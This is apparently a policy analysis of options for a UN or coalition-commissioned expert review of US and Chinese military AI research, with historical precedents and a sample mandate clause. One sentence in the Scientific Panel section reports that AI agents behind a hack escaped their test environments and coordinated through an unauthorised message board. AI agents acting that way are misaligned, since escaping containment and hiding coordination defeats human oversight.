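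Enthusiasm of this kind is hard to sustain on the Council because elected members serve only two years. South Korea's term ended in December 2025, and Greece's and Pakistan's end in December 2026. Proposing, drafting and adopting a review could easily take longer than one term.

A vote would be close even if nobody could veto it. If the United States, China and Russia all withheld their support, the nine votes needed would have to come from the other twelve members. Supporters would need seven of the ten elected members if France and Britain voted in favour, and nine if they didn't. All ten abstained on Russia's proposal in 2022. They had reasons specific to that case, including doubts about Russia's evidence, but the vote still suggests that small countries avoid taking sides when one great power accuses another. A review of both the United States and China would be easier to support than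 an accusation against one of them, but it would give both countries a reason to press smaller ones to vote no.

### Two proposals for bringing in experts

Researchers who study the Council agree that it lacks technical knowledge, and they have looked for remedies that would not need a new body. Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, which the NYU centre subtitled "Aware but Unwired", describes five gaps:

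- The Council has no regular access to technical experts on AI risks.
- It does not consistently consider AI when it discusses particular countries.
- Its existing methods have trouble establishing who is responsible when AI causes harm.
- It has not worked out when AI amounts to a threat to the peace.
- It lags behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work.

A review would help most with the first gap, and perhaps a little with the third. But the NYU paper concludes that the permanent members do not currently agree enough to create a dedicated subsidiary body. It recommends adapting what the Council already has, for example by holding regular briefings on AI and asking existing expert bodies to watch for violations that involve new technology. It also predicts that the permanent members developing military AI will resist regulation of it.

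This is a realistic judgement of the politics, but the remedies would mostly not cover the two countries with the most advanced research. The Council's existing expert bodies mainly monitor sanctions on countries and armed groups, and no UN sanctions apply to the United States or China. An expert who examines drone wreckage in a civil war might identify a Chinese component but could not learn from it how the Chinese military tests its targeting software.

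The NYU paper is more hopeful about the debates, arguing that governments help form customary international law when they keep repeating ideas such as "meaningful human control" in the Council, the Assembly and elsewhere. This argument has some merit because customary law develops from what states do and what they accept as law. But a country that consistently objects while a rule is forming is usually not bound by it, and American officials have been objecting loudly. The American and Chinese glossaries also define meaningful human control differently, so governments may be repeating the same phrase without agreeing on a rule.

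Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) makes a more specific proposal, for an Informal Expert Group on Technology, Peace and Security. Council members have used similar groups since 2009 to hear from UN staff about protecting civilians, and since 2016 about women, peace and security. Despite the name, such groups consist mostly of the Council's own diplomats, and specialists brief them.

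Such a group could meet without a vote, and no member could veto a briefing. A machine-learning researcher could explain why testing a system in clear weather is a poor way to predict how it performs in smoke. Diplomats who had heard several briefings would write better questions for a review panel. The group would not normally investigate or publish findings of its own, so it could not replace that panel, and Washington could ignore it.

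Security Council Report also recommends keeping a list of language on technology that the Council has already agreed, so that new members do not have to start again. This would partly address the problem of two-year terms. It further suggests forming a group of governments, companies and other organisations to share analysis, and voluntary commitments by countries that want discussion of the subject to continue.

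Security Council Report warns that the dangers of a new technology may become fully visible only after militaries have deployed it widely, when those dangers will be harder to contain. If so, the Council should want information about research and testing before a system enters service. This argument supports a review more strongly than the recommendations in Security Council Report do. Security Council Report does not propose examining any country's laboratories, and it found that divisions among the permanent members had limited agreement even on ordinary texts.

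### The General Assembly's resolutions

All 193 UN members can vote in the General Assembly, and none has a veto. Its resolutions on military AI don't bind governments, but the votes on them show how many countries want the subject on the UN's agenda.

South Korea and the Netherlands proposed the first General Assembly resolution on military AI in 2024. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved the draft by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions (United Nations, *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*). Only Russia and North Korea voted against it. The Assembly adopted it that December as resolution 79/239. The UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024) affirms that international law applies to AI in the military domain throughout its "life cycle". A weapon's life cycle begins before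 its use, so this wording can cover laboratory research, but it does not require anyone to disclose that research.

The resolution asked Secretary-General Guterres to collect the views of governments and others and write a report, which he published in 2025. He recommended that states begin a dedicated process on military AI. The report is the closest the UN has come so far to reviewing the subject, but his staff relied on voluntary submissions and had no mandate to investigate whether governments tested their weapons as they claimed.

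The Assembly adopted a second resolution, 80/58, in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it. If the Council had voted on the same text as a substantive resolution, either the American or the Russian vote would have been enough to defeat it.

Governments were much more divided over a separate resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and the United States and Russia again opposed it. Almost every government will vote for a discussion of military AI, but fewer will support a text that concerns the nuclear powers' most sensitive systems. A review of American and Chinese research would involve those systems more directly.

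### Three days in Geneva

Resolution 80/58 led to the first UN meeting devoted to military AI in general, held in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism* (Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, 2026) describes it as the second stage of the process that began with the Secretary-General's report. Governments, researchers and campaign groups attended and discussed Maven's part in the war with Iran, although the Americans were not there to answer questions.

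Klare reports that participants considered non-binding measures, including information exchanges, as well as a ban on AI in targeting systems. They agreed on none of these, though most wanted to keep talking. Just Security found that most governments at the meeting favoured a permanent process open to all UN members, and that many had an open-ended working group in mind. Any country can join such a group, which usually meets for several years and then reports to the Assembly. Several governments wanted the new talks to focus on a few practical subjects, such as confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems.

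A working group of that kind could help the two countries exchange information without investigating them. For example, it could agree on a standard form for describing how militaries test AI and invite all states to fill it in. China might accept such a form more readily than one drafted by the Pentagon. But participation could decline, as it did with the UN's form for reporting military spending, where it fell by about half.

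The Assembly could create the group by majority vote, but the rules for its work would need separate agreement. Just Security suggests that a consensus rule might attract the United States and Russia, because they could block any outcome they disliked. For a fact-finding review, a consensus rule would be worse than the Security Council's rules, because every participant would have a veto instead of only five countries.

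South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-jin, proposed that governments use the months after the meeting to think about what the Assembly should do next. The First Committee was due to return to the subject in October 2026, but it is unclear whether the committee agreed on a working group that autumn. Some governments had reason to wait because a conference on autonomous weapons would not finish until November.

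### Autonomous weapons

The talks on autonomous weapons are older and narrower than those on military AI. Since 2016 a group of government experts has met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that limits weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. The group works by consensus, which is one reason major military powers prefer it to the General Assembly.

In September 2026 the experts adopted a text that could be a basis for negotiating new law. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and some other states weakened the text. The final version dropped references to design, development, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

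These deletions bear directly on a review of research, because governments removed wording that would have brought weapons research into an international text. A text about use covers questions such as whether a commander may lawfully send a drone to attack a convoy. If it also covered design and development, it could address how engineers had tested the drone and whether they could explain its mistakes. Governments may have had various reasons for the changes, including a wish to keep the text short and close to existing law.

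The treaty's members then met from 16 to 21 November to decide whether to start negotiations. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that they extended the discussions by two years after Russian opposition softened the agreement. A year earlier, Guterres was still asking for a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

Lex International, a Geneva philanthropic group, named the United States, Russia, India and Israel as the main opponents of negotiations on autonomous weapons, and said Brazil, Ireland and Norway were leading the effort to begin them, according to The Express Tribune (2026). In the General Assembly, which does not need consensus, 163 states supported a resolution on these weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That majority can pass resolutions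 every year, but the countries that build most of the weapons can still refuse to negotiate.

### The Scientific Panel and the disarmament institute

The UN already has a 40-member Scientific Panel of AI experts, which Bengio co-chairs. The General Assembly approved its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel has worked quickly, and by September it had described how the OpenAI agents behind July's Hugging Face hack got out of their test environments and coordinated through an unauthorised message board.

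The panel could not study a military version of that incident, because the Assembly limited it to non-military AI. This boundary is awkward when the same model has both civilian and military uses. The panel could study how a commercial model behaves when it helps an office worker plan a delivery, but not how it helps an officer choose a target once the Pentagon has connected it to Maven, although some of the weaknesses might be the same.

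The Assembly could extend the panel's remit by another vote. This would avoid the need for a new panel, but it might damage the existing one. Governments accepted the limit when they set up the panel, and some might stop cooperating on civilian AI if its members began asking about weapons. The panel's scientists also may not know how militaries test and use weapons.

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), a research body in Geneva, has less formal authority and better relations with the major powers. In June 2026 it opened a centre on AI, peace and security. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, said the centre had received money from all five permanent members of the Security Council, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). These include the United States, which otherwise opposes most UN work on AI.

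In October the centre announced a forum on military AI for governments, companies and researchers, though Geiss was vague about what it would do. The centre is also writing voluntary guidelines for companies, because their design decisions affect whether a weapon is reliable. UNIDIR would be a suitable publisher for a comparison of what the US and Chinese militaries say about testing. But it depends on voluntary funding, so it would probably be careful about findings that offended its largest donors. US funding also does not entitle it to see test reports.

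### Summits and a commission outside the UN

The Netherlands began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. The United States and China both endorsed the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague. Only the United States endorsed the text of the second, in Seoul in 2024, and neither country joined the declaration at the third, in Spain in February 2026. Just Security reports that Kenya will host another in Nairobi in April 2027.

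The Dutch government also set up an international commission of experts on military AI, led by the former South Korean foreign minister Yun Byung-se. The commission published its report on the technology's risks and governance in September 2025. No UN body had to authorise the commission, so nobody could veto it. It studied military AI in general and did not investigate particular countries' programmes. Even so, it is the best existing example of how a few governments could pay for a serious public study.

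A coalition can also lose legitimacy by choosing its members. The organisers left Russia out of the REAIM summits because it had invaded Ukraine. In Geneva the Russian delegation called the process "destructive" and accused a narrow group of countries of imposing ready-made solutions. China could make a similar complaint about a review led by the Netherlands and South Korea, since both are American allies. China would find it harder to dismiss a review that Brazil, Kenya and Singapore had helped to commission.

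### Who could commission a review

The Security Council is the most authoritative body that could order a review, but going through it would risk a veto and give the reviewers little extra access.

| Commissioner | Authority | Access to research | Exposure to a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | Can bind governments if the resolution says so | Voluntary in practice, because Washington and Beijing can block an order to cooperate | Certain for a binding resolution, disputed for a panel created by procedural vote |
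| General Assembly | Can recommend, with the backing of most countries | Voluntary | None, unless it gives the work to a group that decides by consensus |
| Secretary-General | Can ask questions and draw attention to a danger | Voluntary, perhaps helped by private contacts | None for a report on his own initiative, though the permanent members have other means of pressure |
| Coalition of states | Speaks only for its members | Its members' own programmes, and public sources on everyone else | None |

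The General Assembly looks like the best UN route for getting a report written. Recommendations on peace and security need two thirds of the members voting, and resolution 80/58 received 97% of the votes cast for or against. The Assembly could ask the Secretary-General to appoint experts, and the United States and China could not stop the appointment. Support would fall, because many governments that voted for a meeting would hesitate to investigate two named countries. A request for a study of all countries with large military AI programmes might keep more of that support, and smaller states would not have to accuse anyone.

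Funding would be another weakness. The United States and China are responsible for about 42% of the UN's regular budget, and late payments have already forced the organisation to cut its work. A small panel might cost only a few million dollars, which other governments could easily cover with voluntary contributions, but they would then have to show that their money had not influenced the conclusions.

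The Secretary-General could act fastest, but the timing is poor. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Is the Role of the UN Secretary-General?*, Guterres leaves in December 2026 and his successor takes office in January. Guterres has been outspoken about military AI and no longer needs support for another term, but he doesn't have time to complete a review. His successor will have time but may not want to start by quarrelling with the United States and China, the two largest contributors to the UN budget.

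A coalition could begin without waiting for any of this. Its members could first describe how they test their own military AI, in the format they would like the United States and China to use. They would then have a better answer if a Chinese or American official asked why his country should be the first to share information.

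## How earlier expert bodies fared

The UN has appointed experts to examine weapons since 1946. Some could enter almost any building in the country they were investigating, while others had only published documents and whatever governments chose to send them. The experts with the most access investigated Iraq, a defeated country. No Security Council body appears to have ever had the right to enter a permanent member's weapons laboratories.

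### The atomic bomb

The General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, created an Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways of eliminating the bombs and keeping atomic energy peaceful. Its members were the eleven countries on the Security Council plus Canada, and it reported to the Council.

In March 1946 a committee in Washington under Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, released a report by five consultants on controlling atomic energy. The consultants included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and were chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. They doubted that inspectors could police national atomic industries, because the same plants could make fuel for reactors or material for bombs, and inspectors would have to guess which the engineers intended. They proposed that an international authority own the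 uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself. An inspector who found a nationally run plant of this kind would then not need to establish its purpose, because having one would break the rules.

The report also proposed that the United States share basic theory at the start, so that other governments could negotiate sensibly, and release more as the controls came into force. President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. According to a Department of Energy history, Baruch added penalties for violators that no country could veto. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, answered with a draft treaty that would ban the bomb first and require all stocks to be destroyed within three months. Under that treaty, the United States would have given up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

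The commission had no right to visit laboratories. Its scientific committee, working mainly from published information and American papers, agreed in September 1946 that it saw no technical reason control could not work, but the governments' other disagreements remained. The commission sent its first report to the Council after 28 weeks and 82 meetings, by Time's count. The vote was ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper story reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The report included Baruch's condition on the veto, which Gromyko said violated the UN Charter.

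In June 1948, two years into the UN Atomic Energy Commission's work, Gromyko was still insisting that a ban on atomic weapons come before inspections. "Before you control anything you must decide for what purpose", he told the Security Council (UN Security Council, *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting*, 1948). He accepted that inspections could supplement a ban, but thought them pointless without one. Later that month, the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving the commission's work. The commission gave up in July 1949, and the Council took up its chairman's letter reporting this on 16 September (UN Security Council, *446th and 447th Meetings*, 1949). By then the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb, though Truman did not announce this until the following week.

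Better drafting might not have saved the plan. The United States kept making bombs throughout the talks, and inspections would have exposed the secret Soviet programme. According to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable. The veto was also a real difficulty, because the United States expected that nobody would ever punish a violation if members could veto the punishment. The Soviet Union expected an authority without a veto to follow American wishes, since most of the commission's members usually voted with the United States.

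If a review of military AI research only published its findings, it would need no ban or penalties, so it could avoid the arguments over both. But countries would still fear being inspected while they were behind. The review also couldn't use the consultants' solution, because nobody is likely to hand the world's data centres to an international authority.

### Counting armies

The Security Council itself set up the Commission for Conventional Armaments in February 1947, with the Soviet Union abstaining. The commission's members were the countries on the Council. That July, the Council approved a plan of work (UN Security Council, 1947), and the first item was to decide which weapons the commission should consider. The commission took until August 1948 to do this. It left out "weapons of mass destruction", which it defined as atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons,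 plus any future weapon with similar effects. Diplomats still use the definition, which may be the commission's most lasting achievement.

In 1949 France proposed a census of troops and conventional weapons, with international checks on the figures. The Soviet Union wanted atomic weapons included, since otherwise the Americans could leave out their main advantage. Moscow had also proposed that the five permanent members give full official data on their forces to a control body within the Security Council. Both sides had proposed disclosing military information, but they could not agree on what it should cover.

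The Soviet Union vetoed the French plan in October 1949. The General Assembly then endorsed it by 44 votes to 5, but could not make any country supply figures. In April 1950 the Soviet Union left the commission in a dispute over who should represent China, and the Council dissolved it two years later. The commission never published a verified count of any country's forces.

The same argument about scope could easily arise over AI. A review of the largest AI models would probably expose more about the United States, which has far more computing power. China might then ask the reviewers to look at something else.

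### Inspectors in Iraq

After a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, the Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) dealt with nuclear weapons. According to a United Nations account of its mandate, UNSCOM could choose additional sites to inspect. Iraq promised immediate access in July 1991. A United Nations chronology records that by September Iraq had blocked the first team that wanted to use helicopters.

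UNSCOM did best with weapons it could count. Iraq had imported 819 long-range missiles from the Soviet Union, and UNSCOM accounted for 817 of them. It also supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 filled and empty chemical munitions.

Research was much harder to uncover. In August 1991 Iraq told the first biological inspectors that it had done research only "for defensive military purposes". In fact it had put anthrax and botulinum toxin into bombs and missile warheads. Inspectors visited Iraq's main production plant, Al Hakam, that year, but Iraq insisted for years that the plant was civilian.

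Sales records eventually exposed Iraq's biological weapons programme. Foreign suppliers had sold Iraq about 39 tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria, while its hospitals needed less than 200 kilograms a year. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents. After the head of its weapons programmes defected in August, it also admitted that it had filled weapons with them. UNSCOM still reported in January 1999 that it could not verify that Iraq's biological declaration was complete.

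UNSCOM could go almost anywhere in Iraq, but it still needed four years and outside records to prove that Al Hakam was a biological weapons plant. Targeting software is more like the bacteria produced there than like Iraq's missiles, because its purpose is hard to establish by inspection alone.

UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. Weeks later, newspapers reported that American intelligence had used the inspections to spy. Governments had lent UNSCOM most of its experts and paid their salaries, which made the accusation easier to believe. In notes from a Washington Institute forum, de Messieres attributed UNSCOM's weakness to shaky political support. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait* lists 39 Council resolutions on the subject from 1992 to 2002, but the Council's members could not agree on how to make Iraq comply.

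The Council then tried something closer to an expert review. On 30 January 1999 its president announced a panel under Brazil's ambassador, Celso Amorim, to assess what the inspectors had achieved and recommend what to do next. The panel did no inspections of its own, and Amorim sent its report to the Council eight weeks later in *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999). The panel concluded that "the bulk of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes has been eliminated" (quoted by the Arms Control Association), but that important questions remained. Later evidence supported this. The panel could work quickly because inspectors had already spent more than seven years collecting evidence, whereas reviewers of American and Chinese AI would have no such archive.

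The Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with UNMOVIC, which employed its own staff instead of borrowing them. Iraq did not let UNMOVIC's inspectors in until November 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade. UNMOVIC soon had about 260 people in Iraq, including about 100 inspectors. In less than four months, the inspectors carried out 731 inspections and made Iraq destroy about 70 missiles that exceeded the permitted range. They found no stockpiles of banned weapons but could not rule them out before they had to leave in March 2003, days before the invasion began. American-led search teams later found no stockpiles either. The inspectors had given the Council better information than US intelligence agencies had, but it did not prevent the war.

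### Chemical attacks in Syria

In August 2015 the Council voted unanimously to create the Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria's civil war. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty banning these weapons, already had a team that could confirm an attack but not assign blame. The UN and the OPCW ran the new body together, under a three-person leadership panel.

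The Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, issued seven reports in about two years, blaming the Syrian government for four chemical attacks and Islamic State for two. The most serious case was the sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Investigators judged a visit there too dangerous, so they relied on samples, witnesses, videos and satellite images.

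Russia, Syria's ally, had voted to create the mechanism and to renew it in 2016. On 24 October 2017, two days before the report on Khan Shaykhun, it vetoed another one-year renewal. Eleven members voted in favour, and only Bolivia joined Russia in voting against (UN News, 2017). Russia vetoed a second American draft on 16 November. The next day it vetoed a Japanese proposal for a 30-day extension, and the mechanism closed at midnight.

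Russia rejected the findings and said the mechanism needed substantial reform, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*. Russia reasonably complained that nobody had visited the site. But the Japanese draft would also have asked the Secretary-General for proposals on the mechanism's structure and methods within 20 days, according to a United Nations press release. A government that mainly wanted better methods had little reason to veto it. Most Council members publicly supported the findings, according to Security Council Report (2017).

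Other governments got round the veto in June 2018, when the members of the chemical weapons treaty voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify attackers itself. Its investigators have since blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, including one in Douma that killed dozens of people. Military AI has no comparable treaty organisation that could take over if the Council closed a review.

### The North Korea panel and its replacement

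The Council's panel of experts on North Korea lasted much longer, from 2009 to 2024. It had seven experts at first and later eight, including one from each permanent member of the Council. They monitored UN sanctions on North Korea's weapons programmes but could not work inside the country. They used shipping data, satellite images, seized cargo and information from governments, and usually reported twice a year. Their last report, in March 2024, described an investigation into 58 suspected North Korean cyberattacks, which had brought in roughly $3 billion.

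China blocked the release of one of the panel's reports in 2011, but it leaked. In 2018 the United States accused Russia of pressing the panel to change another. Having Russian and Chinese experts on the panel gave those governments a way to influence the text, but also made the findings harder for them to dismiss.

On 28 March 2024, thirteen Security Council members voted to renew the panel of experts monitoring sanctions on North Korea, China abstained, and Russia vetoed the renewal. Russia had wanted the sanctions themselves to need renewal every year, and China supported the idea, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*. The United States refused. Russia also had a more direct interest in ending the panel, because it had been investigating Russia's use of North Korean weapons in Ukraine. CSIS's *Russia's Veto* calls the vote arguably the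 third step in a systematic Russian effort to undermine the sanctions.

Eleven governments, including the United States, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team in October 2024 to continue the work. Its steering committee first met in Washington the following February, according to 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025). The team has published three reports:

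- May 2025: military cooperation between North Korea and Russia;
- October 2025: cyberattacks and North Koreans doing IT work abroad;
- September 2026: North Korean workers in other countries.

The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that North Korean workers abroad earned the country between $450 million and $800 million in 2025. It draws on public sources and information from the team's eleven member governments. The team told 35 countries about its findings before publication and included replies that added something new. Its figures are still very uncertain, and its estimate of the number of workers in China alone ranges from 20,000 to 70,000.

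North Korea called the team a US-backed "ghost group", according to Hou's *North Korea denounces MSMT as 'ghost group' over its overseas labor findings* (2026). Some friendlier Council members seem to think the team has less authority than a body created by the Council, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), which suggests adding members and explaining more about how the team works. Governments have nevertheless acted on the same problems. The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the eleven and the European Union welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korea's cyberattacks and overseas workers.

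Private researchers have also filled part of the gap. In June 2026, a human rights group in Seoul and a British research firm reported that North Korea's banned coal exports had rebounded after the UN stopped monitoring them (AsiaOne, *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses*, 2026). The panel's closure may have contributed, though North Korea's closer relations with Russia could explain some of the rise.

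A panel can also fail before it starts work. In September 2025 the Council's old sanctions on Iran came back into force, along with authority for a panel of experts. The Secretary-General proposed members, but the Council never approved them, so the panel existed for a year without any experts. Newsday's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reports that Russia and China then vetoed an extension, though eleven members supported it.

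### Reviews that depend on consent

Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted unanimously in 2004, requires every country to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. Up to nine experts help a Council committee track progress. They read the laws and the reports that governments send, then fill in a long standard table for each country. They visit countries only by invitation. The United States hosted the committee's first such visit in 2011.

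The experts do not judge whether a government enforces its laws or inspect its weapons. This limits what others can learn from their work, but it has also kept the committee out of political disputes. In November 2022, the Council unanimously extended the committee's mandate for ten years, even though Russia and the West were divided over Ukraine. A similar table could record how each military says it tests AI and who must approve a weapon, but it would not show whether the militaries follow those rules.

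The Secretary-General can also investigate alleged chemical or biological attacks when any UN member asks him to. The General Assembly established this arrangement in 1987 and the Council endorsed it a year later. Governments nominate experts and laboratories in advance, and the Secretary-General assembles a team from the list. He doesn't need a Council vote to start, but his team needs the host country's permission to enter.

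Syria agreed to admit a team of investigators in August 2013. Three days after the team arrived in Damascus, rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in the suburb of Ghouta. The investigators reached the area within a week, and by mid-September they had published clear evidence of sarin. Their mandate did not allow them to say who had fired the rockets. The report made it much harder to deny that an attack had happened, but it did not persuade Syria to disarm. Syria had agreed to give up its chemical weapons a few days before the report came out, while the United States was threatening air strikes. The Council unanimously backed the disarmament plan later that month.

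The newest of these bodies is a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, which the General Assembly created on 24 December 2024 by 136 votes to 3, with 29 abstentions (UN General Assembly's *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024)). In the earlier committee vote, Britain, France and Russia opposed the panel, the United States abstained and China voted in favour (Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*). Any of the three opponents could have vetoed it in the Security Council. Britain argued that the world already knew how devastating a nuclear war would be (The Guardian's *UK says it voted against UN nuclear war panel*).

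The Secretary-General appointed the 21 members of the Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War after inviting nominations from governments and the public. They include Manvendra Dubey, a climate scientist at the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, and Zhao Wuwen of its Chinese counterpart, the China Academy of Engineering Physics (United Nations' *Secretary-General Announces Members of Independent Scientific Panel on Effects of Nuclear War*). Both serve in a personal capacity. Seven working groups are studying subjects such as radiation, climate and farming, and the panel meets every three months (The Japan Times). Its report is due in 2027.

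The nuclear panel is an encouraging precedent for putting American and Chinese specialists on one panel about AI. But it studies what nuclear weapons would do to cities, crops and the atmosphere, so its members can use published science and never need to discuss a warhead's design. An AI panel could also use published science to study the general causes of targeting errors, though it would need official help to find out how often a particular system makes them.

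### Access to a permanent member's research

None of these bodies could compel a permanent member to open its military research. The American plan of 1946 would have given an international authority that power over atomic energy, and the French census would have sent teams to check the great powers' declared forces, but the Soviet Union blocked both proposals. UNSCOM could compel access only in Iraq.

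In the early 1980s a UN team tried to investigate US claims that the Soviet Union, a permanent member of the Security Council, and its allies had used toxins known as "yellow rain" in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. The General Assembly had requested the investigation, and the Secretary-General appointed four experts. The governments concerned would not admit them to the areas of the alleged attacks, so the experts interviewed refugees in Thailand and Pakistan. They reported in 1982 that they could neither prove the claims nor dismiss them. Scientists later found that yellow spots collected as evidence consisted largely of pollen from bee droppings. Reviewers who cannot visit a laboratory could have just as much trouble recognizing a mistaken accusation about a secret AI weapon.

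Permanent members have accepted inspections of some military research, but only under a treaty. All five belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets OPCW inspectors into the few laboratories where a military makes small amounts of nerve agent to test masks and antidotes. The inspectors mainly check quantities and look for signs of banned production, and do not assess how good the research is. Any member can also demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, but none is known to have done so.

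### What helped a body last or learn something

The table gives votes as for, against and abstaining.

| Body | Creating vote | People | Published work | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission | Assembly, unanimous | 12 governments | 3 reports | Deadlocked by 1949; dissolved in 1952 |
| Commission for Conventional Armaments | Council, 10–0–1 | 11 governments | A census plan, but no census | Soviet departure in 1950; dissolved in 1952 |
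| UNSCOM | Council, 12–1–2 | Mostly borrowed experts | Regular reports from 1991 | Left before air strikes; replaced in 1999 |
| UNMOVIC | Council, 11–0–4 | About 260 in Iraq | Quarterly reports | Left before the invasion; closed in 2007 |
| Syria mechanism | Council, 15–0 | 3 leaders and their staff | 7 reports | Russian vetoes in 2017 |
| North Korea panel | Council, 15–0 | 7, later 8 | Usually 2 reports a year | Russian veto in 2024 |
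| Resolution 1540 experts | Council, 15–0 | Up to 9 | Tables of each country's laws | Committee's mandate runs to 2032 |
| Secretary-General's mechanism | Assembly, by consensus | A new team for each case | Reports on its investigations | Still available |
| Nuclear war panel | Assembly, 136–3–29 | 21 | Report due in 2027 | Still working |
| Monitoring team on North Korea | None | 11 governments | 3 reports | Still working |

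Initial unanimous support did little to protect expert bodies. Russia voted for both the Syria mechanism and the North Korea panel, then closed them when their work began to embarrass Russia or its allies. China or the United States could likewise vote to begin an AI review, then withdraw support if the reviewers reported unwelcome findings.

How long each body lasted depended largely on the rules for ending it. Those two bodies needed regular renewal, so Russia could close them with a single veto. UNSCOM and UNMOVIC had no expiry date, and the Council had to pass a resolution to shut them. UNMOVIC therefore stayed open for more than four years after its last inspection in Iraq, with little left to do. Amorim's panel avoided both problems by producing one report in eight weeks. If an AI review had enough time and money to produce a single report, its opponents would have no renewal to veto.

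The bodies that lasted also tended to avoid blaming anyone. The 1540 experts describe countries' laws, and the 2013 investigators in Syria confirmed that sarin had been used but did not name the attacker. They did publish the directions from which two rockets had apparently come, and outsiders traced those directions back to a Syrian army base. Later studies found that the rockets could not have flown that far, so leaving the conclusion to readers has risks too. Ten bodies are too few to prove that avoiding blame helps a body survive, especially when the politics differed so much.

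Having evidence the suspect did not control mattered more to useful findings than the size of the staff. Inspectors used foreign sales records to expose Iraq's biological programme, and laboratory tests of samples confirmed that sarin was used in Ghouta. The eight experts on North Korea had no access to the country but learned a good deal from ships, satellites and seized cargo. An AI review would have contracts, budgets and satellite images, and perhaps wreckage from wars in which the systems were used. It would have much less independent evidence about a system that had never left the laboratory.

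## Setting up and running the review

The mandate for a review of military AI research would have to specify what the experts should find out, which years and countries they should cover, who they should be, and what they could publish. No government seems to have written such a mandate, so a first draft would have to borrow from those of panels on other subjects. The drafter would need to start with what the experts should find out, because that largely determines how hard Washington and Beijing would try to stop the review.

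### Three possible mandates

This table's estimates of the chances of a block are judgements based on how the two governments have voted and what they have refused to disclose.

| | General assessment of risks | Study of how states test | Investigation of named programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How do AI-enabled military systems fail, and which failures could lead to war? | What must armed forces do before they field a system, and after they change it? | Do Maven and a comparable Chinese system work as their owners claim? |
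| Needed from the two governments | Nothing | Written answers, and preferably a briefing | Test reports, error rates, and engineers who are free to talk |
| Chance of a block in the Security Council | High, mainly from the United States | High, from the United States and perhaps others | Close to certain |
| Chance of defeat in the General Assembly | Low | Moderate, and lower if it covers many countries | High |

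A general assessment would be the easiest to approve, but the commission that the Dutch government set up published one in 2025. Another would be worth doing only if it used newer evidence, for example from the war with Iran.

An investigation of named programmes would answer the most interesting question if the experts had access to them. They probably wouldn't, so they would have to rely on the same public documents as everyone else. The two governments could then point out that the experts had not seen the systems they were writing about.

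The study of testing asks for less and could survive a refusal. If Beijing ignored the questionnaire, the panel could still compare whatever rules each military had published. The main clause might read:

> The panel shall report what each covered state requires its armed forces to do (a) before they field an AI-enabled military system, (b) after they change its software, and (c) after it fails in service. For each requirement, the panel shall state what evidence it found that the armed forces comply.

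The second sentence keeps the report from being just a list of promises, because it requires the panel to write "none found" where it has no evidence. That entry is uncomfortable for a government but hard to call unfair.

Drafters can test a mandate by writing a finding it might produce and asking what evidence would prove it. For example, anyone could check the finding "State A requires new trials after an update, and two published audits describe such trials" by looking up the audits. A mandate to "assess the responsible use of military AI" fails the test because two honest experts could read the same evidence and disagree about whether the use was responsible.

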